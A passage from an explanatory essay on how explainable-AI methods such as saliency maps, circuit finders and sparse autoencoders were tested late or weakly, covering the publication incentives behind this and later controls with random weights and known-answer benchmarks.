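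The lowest figure comes from Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers with terms for explainable AI in the title or abstract, then searched those titles and abstracts for phrases such as "user evaluation" and "human experiment". This left 253 papers, or 237 after they removed 16 that were off topic. Of these, 128 had tested an explanation with people, which is 54 per cent of the 237 but 0.7 per cent of the 18,254.

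The 0.7 per cent figure is a lower limit and probably far too low. The search terms did not include "user study", one of the most common names for such an experiment, so the search would have missed abstracts that used only that phrase. Suh and colleagues argue that even a tenfold error would raise the figure only to 7 per cent, but Nauta and colleagues found 22 per cent by reading the papers. Also, studies with people measure something other than faithfulness.

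### What researchers said about the rewards

Testimony can suggest why researchers published what they did. In *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, Lipton and Steinhardt (2018) wrote that peer review in their field "places a premium on technical novelty". In their view, authors responded by proposing several changes at once without checking which one had improved the results. Lipton recalled that an experienced colleague had recommended adding equations to a paper, and had meant this as a frank description of how reviewing worked. Lipton and Steinhardt also suspected that the field's rapid growth since about 2012 had brought in inexperienced reviewers who were more likely to demand novel designs.

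This supports the first two steps, and it comes from people who knew the system well. But Lipton and Steinhardt called their account of the causes speculation. They were also writing about machine learning as a whole, and mostly about weak experiments in method papers, not a lack of papers devoted to testing. They even praised influential work that introduced no algorithm, such as the discovery that deep networks can memorise random labels, which the label test for saliency maps later relied on.

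A serious objection is that research benefits from specialisation, with some people inventing methods and others checking them later, so a delay before testing just reflects a division of labour. This is reasonable while a method stays among researchers who know that nobody has checked it, but saliency maps were already in use on medical images.

Sculley, Snoek and colleagues (2018) made a related complaint in *Winner's Curse?*, a workshop paper at ICLR, a major machine learning conference. They argued that researchers had come to treat experiments as contests to win, and that rigour had not kept up with the pace of new results. They too were giving their view of the whole field.

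The organisers of another major conference, NeurIPS (2021), wrote in April of that year that there were "not enough incentives" to publish work on data and benchmarks there. In recent years the conference had accepted fewer than five papers a year that focused on new datasets and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. The organisers partly blamed guidelines written for papers about algorithms. For example, reviewers were not supposed to know who had written a paper, and a dataset often gives that away. This is the best evidence for the first step, because the people who ran the review process were describing its faults. But the numbers again leave out rejected papers, and they are not specific to saliency maps.

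The organisers responded by creating a separate track for datasets and benchmarks. In *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers*, Vanschoren and Yeung (2021) reported that the track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174. One of that year's papers presented synthetic benchmarks for explanation methods. The number of submissions suggests that researchers follow rewards, as the second step requires. Some of the accepted papers would probably have gone to journals or workshops otherwise, so the amount of work grew less than the jump from about fifteen papers to 174 suggests.

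In the sample of Nauta and colleagues, the number of known-answer tests rose from one in 2017 to twelve in 2020, before the track opened in 2021. Something other than the track must have encouraged researchers to include them.

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) conducted what they called a post-mortem of saliency methods. They blamed the appeal of visualisations, too little checking of the principles behind the methods, a lack of quantitative measures and too few studies with people. Above all, they wanted researchers to state hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong. Theirs is the most detailed of these critiques of saliency research, but it doesn't list publication rewards among the causes, so it doesn't support the incentive argument. The omission doesn't show that rewards were unimportant, because Leavitt and Morcos were advising individual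 researchers and had little reason to discuss how conferences work.

### Tests that brought recognition

Some tests were very well received. NeurIPS chose the 2018 randomization paper by Adebayo and colleagues as a spotlight, a distinction given to a minority of accepted papers. In March 2026 the ranking service Paper Digest ranked it tenth on its list of the most influential papers from the 2018 conference. The Association for Computing Machinery also republished Lipton and Steinhardt's essay criticizing the field's habits in *Queue*, its magazine for practitioners, under the heading *Research for Practice*.

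A preference for novelty can even help a paper that proposes a test. One reviewer began a report on the work of Adebayo and colleagues by describing "a new set of criteria" for judging saliency maps. Researchers may therefore gain more from inventing a test than from running somebody else's test on more methods. This would help explain why later teams kept designing their own benchmarks, which then produced conflicting rankings, but the link is an inference.

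One celebrated paper can't show that tests were easy to publish in general, because we don't see the tests that reviewers rejected or researchers never started. The paper's timing also suggests a better version of the incentive argument, which is that finding a fault in a widely used method attracts more attention than finding one in an obscure method. If so, the reward for testing a method rises as the method spreads, and tests will come late even when reviewers are fair to them. The most popular methods should then receive independent tests first. The record is mixed, since Integrated Gradients had an outside test before it could have become popular, while the gradient map had none for years.

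The people who built the tests had often built methods too. Been Kim co-wrote the SmoothGrad paper in June 2017 and the randomization paper 16 months later. Kim also helped invent PatternNet and TCAV, and worked on remove-and-retrain and on Yang's benchmark. Three of the four researchers behind remove-and-retrain had helped invent PatternNet.

The overlap was just as strong in an earlier test. Six of its eight authors had helped to invent PatternNet. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017), in *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods*, added a constant to every input and checked whether the maps changed, although the shift had no effect on the model. One pixel is enough to show the problem. Let the model compute 3x, so that x = 2 gives 6. Now add 10 to the input and subtract 30 inside the model. The output is

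3 × 12 − 30 = 6

and the gradient is still 3, but gradient times input rises from 3 × 2 = 6 to 3 × 12 = 36. The researchers presented this work at a NeurIPS workshop in 2017. Nauta and colleagues left workshop papers out of their sample, so their count would miss tests published this way.

The overlap is evidence against a strong form of the second step, in which rewards keep researchers who invent methods from testing. These researchers invented methods and ran tests within a year or two. However, several worked at Google, and an established researcher at a large company may be freer to spend a year on a test than a doctoral student who needs publications to find a job. Inventors also had a motive to test, since a good result could promote their own method, but that motive didn't produce the independent tests that were missing.

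### From preprint to publication

If reviewers resisted tests, test papers might have taken longer than method papers to get from preprint to formal publication. The table compares six papers that introduced methods with four that mainly tested or compared them.

| Paper | Preprint | Published | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Methods** | | | |
| DeepLIFT, second paper | Apr 2017 | Aug 2017 | 4 |
| LIME | Feb 2016 | Aug 2016 | 6 |
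| TCAV | Nov 2017 | July 2018 | 8 |
| Grad-CAM | Oct 2016 | Oct 2017 | 12 |
| PatternNet | May 2017 | May 2018 | 12 |
| Oramas and colleagues | Dec 2017 | May 2019 | 17 |
| **Tests** | | | |
| Randomization tests | Oct 2018 | Dec 2018 | 2 |
| Ancona and colleagues' comparison | Nov 2017 | May 2018 | 6 |
| Remove-and-retrain | June 2018 | Dec 2019 | 18 |
| Pixel flipping | Sept 2015 | Nov 2017 | 26 |

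The median is 10 months for the methods and 12 for the tests. But pixel flipping, one of the tests, appeared in a journal, and journals usually take longer than conferences. Without it, the median for the tests falls to 6 months and the order reverses, so the comparison can't support either side.

The intervals also measure reviewers' attitudes poorly. Adebayo and colleagues posted their preprint after the conference had accepted the paper, so their two months don't measure how long acceptance took. Remove-and-retrain's 18 months could reflect hostile reviewers, a slow revision or bad luck. Luck plays a large part in reviewing: NeurIPS had some submissions to its 2021 conference reviewed twice, and afterwards told authors that a rejection may reveal more about the review process than about the paper. A fair comparison would need hundreds of submissions of each type, including the rejected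 ones.

### A young field without an agreed definition

Tests may have been scarce because the field was new. Nauta and colleagues found only five relevant papers from 2014 and three from 2015, followed by steady growth from 2016. With so few people working on explanation, a shortage of independent tests would be unsurprising whatever publication rewarded. But the early counts are low partly because of how the search was done. The papers on the gradient map and guided backpropagation don't have "explain" or "interpret" in their titles, and Nauta and colleagues note that these terms may not yet have been in common use.

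The field's youth explains the rise in testing after 2017 better than the new conference track does, because the rise began before the track did. But youth doesn't explain why the delay was even longer for Garson's algorithm in ecology, an established science, or why inventors of saliency methods who had a test for text or DNA didn't build one for images.

The lack of an agreed definition is another rival explanation for the delay. Lipton and Steinhardt point out that "interpretability" has no generally accepted meaning, so papers that seem to address each other may be about different things. Nauta and colleagues needed twelve properties to cover what researchers meant by a good explanation. A team proposing a test in 2015 would first have had to argue for a definition, and a reviewer who disagreed with it could have rejected the test on those grounds.

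Image classification had the same conferences and the same preference for new methods as saliency research, yet researchers tested their classifiers constantly, because everyone accepted the ImageNet error rate as a measure of success and a better score helped a paper. Saliency maps had no equivalent measure for reviewers to ask for. Springenberg and colleagues gave error rates for their networks but only pictures for guided backpropagation, even though both appeared in the same paper. A general preference for novelty can't explain that difference.

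The lack of a definition is a better excuse for having no common benchmark than for having no simple checks. Researchers could disagree about how to divide credit between two features and still agree that a map of what the model uses should assign no credit to a photograph unconnected to the output.

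## Lessons drawn for interpretability research, and how far later work has followed them

### Say what an explanation claims

Even a simple check requires someone to define what counts as a correct explanation. Haufe and colleagues complain that people who invent explanation methods often skip this step. In their example, Ribeiro and colleagues never defined which features LIME should highlight, so whatever it highlights counts as important and it can't be wrong. This criticism is slightly unfair, because the white-box test in the LIME paper did treat the words a small model used as the correct answer. But that definition applied only to that experiment, and people who used LIME on photographs had no equivalent.

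Haufe and colleagues call for a formal problem statement. Researchers should find out what users need to know and base the statement on that before they design a method, analyse it mathematically, test it on known answers and improve its robustness.

Leavitt and Morcos ask for less, only a claim that an experiment could prove wrong. In one of their examples, the weak claim is that if neurons that prefer particular features matter, we should be able to find some. Finding them proves little, because they could exist without affecting the output. The stronger version predicts that switching off neurons that prefer curves will lower accuracy on round objects, and that switching off the most selective ones will lower it most. For the cancer network, the claim that the map shows what the network relied on could become a prediction that erasing the timestamp will change the diagnosis more than erasing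 an equally large piece of lung.

The main objection is that a definition can be precise and still wrong. Haufe and colleagues concede that nobody can formally prove that a definition matches what users wanted, and under their own requirement, no bit in the parity task would receive credit. But critics could find that fault only because the requirement was written down, so the objection is a reason to revise definitions rather than do without them.

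### Run a control that should find nothing

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where the signal seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because the analysis tested many places without correcting for chance findings. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 1,000 tests on pure noise produce about 50 false findings.

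*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar experiment on BERT, a language model, with random weights. The researchers gave it 300 sentences from film reviews, and an uncorrected analysis still found activity that correlated with whether a review was positive. They argue that every claim about a network should be tested against random versions of it, which need not take much computation. If the trained network's result beats those of all 20 random versions, the probability of this happening by chance is 1/21, or just under 5 per cent.

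Leavitt and Morcos draw the same lesson from saliency maps, where many studies had no baseline for comparison until other researchers supplied one, such as an edge detector.

However, a random network differs from a dead fish because it still transforms its input, so a method that finds structure in it may be right. Binder and colleagues raised a version of this objection against the randomization test. The best response is to match the control to the claim. Random weights are a suitable control for a claim about what a network learned in training, but not for a claim about which of two classes a map explains.

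### Test on a known answer before use

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, argue for starting with artificial data. Their data satisfy the main assumption behind the tools they test, so a tool that fails on them has little chance of working on a real model. Haufe and colleagues agree that a constructed case can rule a method out.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso warn that real networks may have properties nobody has thought to simulate in constructed test cases, and Haufe and colleagues call tests on such cases only a partial validation. A method that passes may therefore still fail on real networks, but that is a poor reason to skip the test, especially when it is quick. Training one tool on the artificial data takes 15 to 20 minutes on a single graphics processor.

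### Keep the method apart from the model

Leavitt and Morcos also want experiments that can show whether a result comes from the method or the network. They cite two studies in which people used saliency maps to predict a network's answers. The maps didn't help in one and helped only slightly in the other. Neither result shows why. The maps may have been wrong, the network may have been hard to predict even with correct maps, or people may have misread the maps. A planted signal would narrow down the possible causes.

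A pragmatist could reply that users only need a combination of method and model that works. This is reasonable for a single classifier. If an explanation helps a developer repair it, it hardly matters whether the success came from the method or the model. But the same method may not succeed on the next classifier. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* treats the pragmatic view favorably but adds that a test of usefulness needs a control too, since a baseless explanation may also score well.

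### Publish tests without making them the goal

The organisers of NeurIPS acted on the lesson that tests deserve publication by opening a track for datasets and benchmarks. Leavitt and Morcos give a scientific reason to publish tests. Several teams that found faults in saliency methods went on to design better ones, and later teams found serious faults in those, so one round of testing was not enough.

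Rewarding new tests can produce competing benchmarks that rank the same methods differently, as happened with saliency maps. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) tried to prevent this in mechanistic interpretability, which aims to work out the algorithm inside a network. They set common tasks, models and measures for comparing methods, with a public leaderboard.

Once a shared benchmark exists, researchers can tune their methods to raise the score without improving the explanations. To limit this risk, Mueller and colleagues chose two of their four tasks because hardly anyone had studied them, and they kept some test questions private. In one task, the private questions use different names and objects from the public ones.

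These precautions stop people from fitting a method to particular questions, but people can still fit it to the measure of success. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that entrants in a competition based on the benchmark did especially well by combining several methods and filtering out parts of the network with unstable effects. These may be real improvements, and trying the winning methods on a network whose algorithm is known would show whether they are.

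### When exploring comes first

Demanding a formal definition and a benchmark for every early idea would end some good ones and could stifle a new field. Leavitt and Morcos call intuition "an indispensable first step", and *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* exempts exploratory work from its requirements because such work is meant to produce hypotheses. It was reasonable to publish the gradient map in 2013 without a known-answer test.

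The exemption for exploratory work should end when other people start to rely on the results. Leavitt and Morcos list nine medical-imaging papers that used saliency methods, the earliest from 2016, two years before the randomization tests. Exploration can't justify that gap, because a doctor who sees a heatmap on an X-ray can't know that the method's inventors meant it as a hypothesis.

### Sparse autoencoders on random networks

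The most popular tool to spread since then gives a chance to see whether researchers followed the lessons. A language model turns each piece of a text into long lists of numbers, called activations. A sparse autoencoder tries to rewrite each list x as a sum of a few directions from a dictionary of thousands:

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + …, where most of the z values are zero

Each direction d should stand for one concept, such as legal language. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, a prominent early paper, appeared in September 2023.

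In January 2025, Heap, Lawson and colleagues applied Adebayo and colleagues' control to autoencoders in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. To score a direction, they had a language model describe the texts that activated it. They then highlighted words in other examples and asked a language model to judge, using the description, whether those were the words that had activated the direction.

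In the largest model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped. In another control, each word received a new random vector every time it appeared, and the scores fell almost to chance. The measure therefore responds to some structure in the activations, but not specifically to what the model learned.

Most directions in the random networks responded to one or a few words. A description such as "the word *however*" is easy to write and check, so it earns a high score even though the network has learned nothing from training. In the trained model, directions in later layers responded to a wider range of words, which suggests more abstract concepts, but the score did not reflect this difference. The fault lies mainly in the score, because the autoencoder may have described the random network correctly, since such a network still keeps different words apart.

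An earlier control had given a more reassuring result. According to Heap and colleagues, Bricken and others found in 2023 that scores of this kind did separate a trained model from a random one. This was the right control, but researchers ran it on a one-layer model, much simpler than the networks they went on to explain. Heap and colleagues found that the gap between trained and random models narrowed as models grew.

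Tests with known answers followed the same pattern. A report from December 2022 showed that autoencoders could recover known directions from artificial data. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) object that such tests typically used only about twice as many directions as dimensions, while in practice the ratio is 32 or more. They therefore built data with 100 dimensions and 3,200 known directions, about 20 of them active at a time.

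When some directions were much more common than others, as in real models, three of the four types of autoencoder recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Yet all four reproduced about 71 per cent of the variation in the data, which researchers would normally take as a good sign. When all directions were equally common, BatchTopK found only 3 of the 3,200, but TopK recovered 99.9 per cent, so testing only under that condition could have made TopK look nearly perfect.

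Korznikov and colleagues also trained autoencoders on real language models while holding some of the autoencoders' parts at or near random values. These scored about as well as normal ones, with 0.87 against 0.90 for how well a language model could describe the directions, and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing the model's knowledge. This is strong evidence against relying on the scores, but one of the baselines is less random than it sounds, because each direction can move until its similarity to its random starting point falls to 0.8. Such a direction can have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, while two random directions in that space typically have a similarity of about 0.02.

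### Networks with a known algorithm

Other researchers have built networks whose algorithm they know, much as *AttributionLab* did for images. The program Tracr translates a short piece of code into a transformer, the type of network behind language models. But most of the weights are zero, so a method that works on such a network might fail on a trained one. *InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) trained more realistic networks to follow the same algorithms.

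Suppose the algorithm computes u = 3x and then outputs u + 2. For x = 1, the output is 5. The experimenters assign one part of the network to u, run the network on x = 1, and replace that part's activity with its activity for x = 4. Since u is now 12, training pushes the network to output 14. If they instead replace the activity of a part with no role in the algorithm, the output should stay at 5. Without that second requirement, unassigned parts could perform some of the computation, and the known answer would be wrong.

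In July 2024 Gupta and colleagues used 16 such networks to compare five methods for finding a circuit, the parts of a network that carry out a task. They later expanded the collection to 86 networks. One method, ACDC, clearly beat a rival, although an earlier comparison on other networks had been much less clear.

Mueller and colleagues included one network with a known circuit in their 2025 benchmark, alongside ordinary language models. For the ordinary models, they could measure only how well a proposed circuit reproduced the model's behaviour. The table shows three of the methods. The best score is 0 for GPT-2, an older language model, and 1 for the known circuit.

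| Method | Distance from GPT-2's behaviour | Recovery of the known circuit |
|---|---|---|
| Testing every connection separately | 0.02 | 0.28 |
| Estimate using integrated gradients | 0.03 | 0.81 |
| Random choice | 0.75 | 0.44 |

Testing every connection did best on GPT-2 but worse than random choice on the known circuit. Mueller and colleagues suggest two reasons: the method is so slow that they ran it on fewer examples, and it ignores how connections work together. One constructed network is weak evidence for rejecting a method, but without the known circuit nobody would have had a reason to doubt this one. The method that did well on both adapts Integrated Gradients to connections inside the network instead of pixels.

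Later teams have reused and extended these known answers. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) uses networks from *InterpBench* to test whether AI agents can explain what each part of a circuit does. The agents receive the correct circuit, so the test doesn't measure whether they can find it. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) moves closer to real use with 35 models that were trained on ordinary text and have a fixed number of neurons firing at each step. The experimenters know which neurons fired but not what each one stands for, so they have only part of the answer.

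### Comparisons with simple tools

Mueller and colleagues also tested whether sparse autoencoders help find where a model stores a particular piece of information, such as the answer to a multiple-choice question. In Google's Gemma-2 model, on easy science questions, altering the autoencoder's directions had the predicted effect 70 per cent of the time on average, compared with 82 per cent for the model's own neurons, which require no extra tool. On addition problems, the two methods performed about equally well.

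*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) reports similar findings from early 2025. One team found that logistic regression, a standard statistical method, detected concepts in a model's activations better than sparse autoencoders did. Another found that prompting a model steered its behaviour better than sparse autoencoders did. A Google DeepMind team published its own negative results and announced that it would give sparse autoencoders lower priority. Most of that team had helped to build Gemma Scope, a large public collection of sparse autoencoders, so this is a clear case of researchers publishing unfavourable results about tools they had helped to build.

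Chanin and Garriga-Alonso reproduced the gap between autoencoders and logistic regression using artificial concepts, so the correct answers were known. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best autoencoder scored about 0.88 at detecting these concepts and logistic regression scored 0.97. Logistic regression had an advantage because it learns from labelled examples, while an autoencoder has to discover the concepts unaided. The comparison is fair for a user who already knows which concept to look for, but less informative for someone hoping to discover unknown ones.

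In May 2026, Chanin then tested some of the measures in SAEBench, the standard collection for evaluating sparse autoencoders, which had been available since December 2024. Chanin applied them to 35 autoencoders trained on artificial data and to a perfect one built from the true directions. One measure checks how well an autoencoder can remove a misleading association, for example between being a doctor and being male. The perfect autoencoder scored below 11 of the 35 trained ones on this measure. With a different setting, better autoencoders tended to get worse scores. Tuning an autoencoder to this measure could therefore have made it worse. Chanin had helped to create SAEBench, so this criticism also came from one of the builders.

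### Have the lags become shorter?

The table compares these tests with two from saliency research. As before, the lags are upper limits.

| Tool | Appeared | Test | Date of test | Lag, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guided backpropagation | Dec 2014 | random weights | Oct 2018 | 3 years 10 months |
| Sparse autoencoders | Sept 2023 | random weights, large models | Jan 2025 | 1 year 4 months |
| Grad-CAM | Oct 2016 | known answer, photographs | July 2019 | 2 years 9 months |
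| Sparse autoencoders | Sept 2023 | known answer, realistic scale | Feb 2026 | 2 years 5 months |
| ACDC | 2023 | known circuits | July 2024 | 1 year 7 months |

The control with random weights came much sooner for sparse autoencoders than for saliency methods, even if we ignore the one-layer control from 2023. Heap and colleagues cite Adebayo and colleagues as the model for their experiment, so this lesson passed from one part of the field to another. The lag was probably also shorter because many more people now work on interpretability and they had code and trained models to share.

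The delay before known-answer tests at a realistic scale shrank much less, and was only four months shorter for sparse autoencoders than for Grad-CAM. In both periods, researchers had easier tests when the tool was new (on text and DNA for saliency methods, and on small artificial datasets for autoencoders) but took years to build tests that resembled actual use.

It is harder to say when researchers made progress on stating claims in advance. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) applies the standard of Leavitt and Morcos to recent studies that intervene on a network's internal parts. It finds that these studies make falsifiable claims more often than other interpretability research does, but that the claims are mostly weak or moderate. Researchers still often lack a stable definition of the part they are changing, a prediction of what the change will do, and a clear standard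 for when the prediction has failed.
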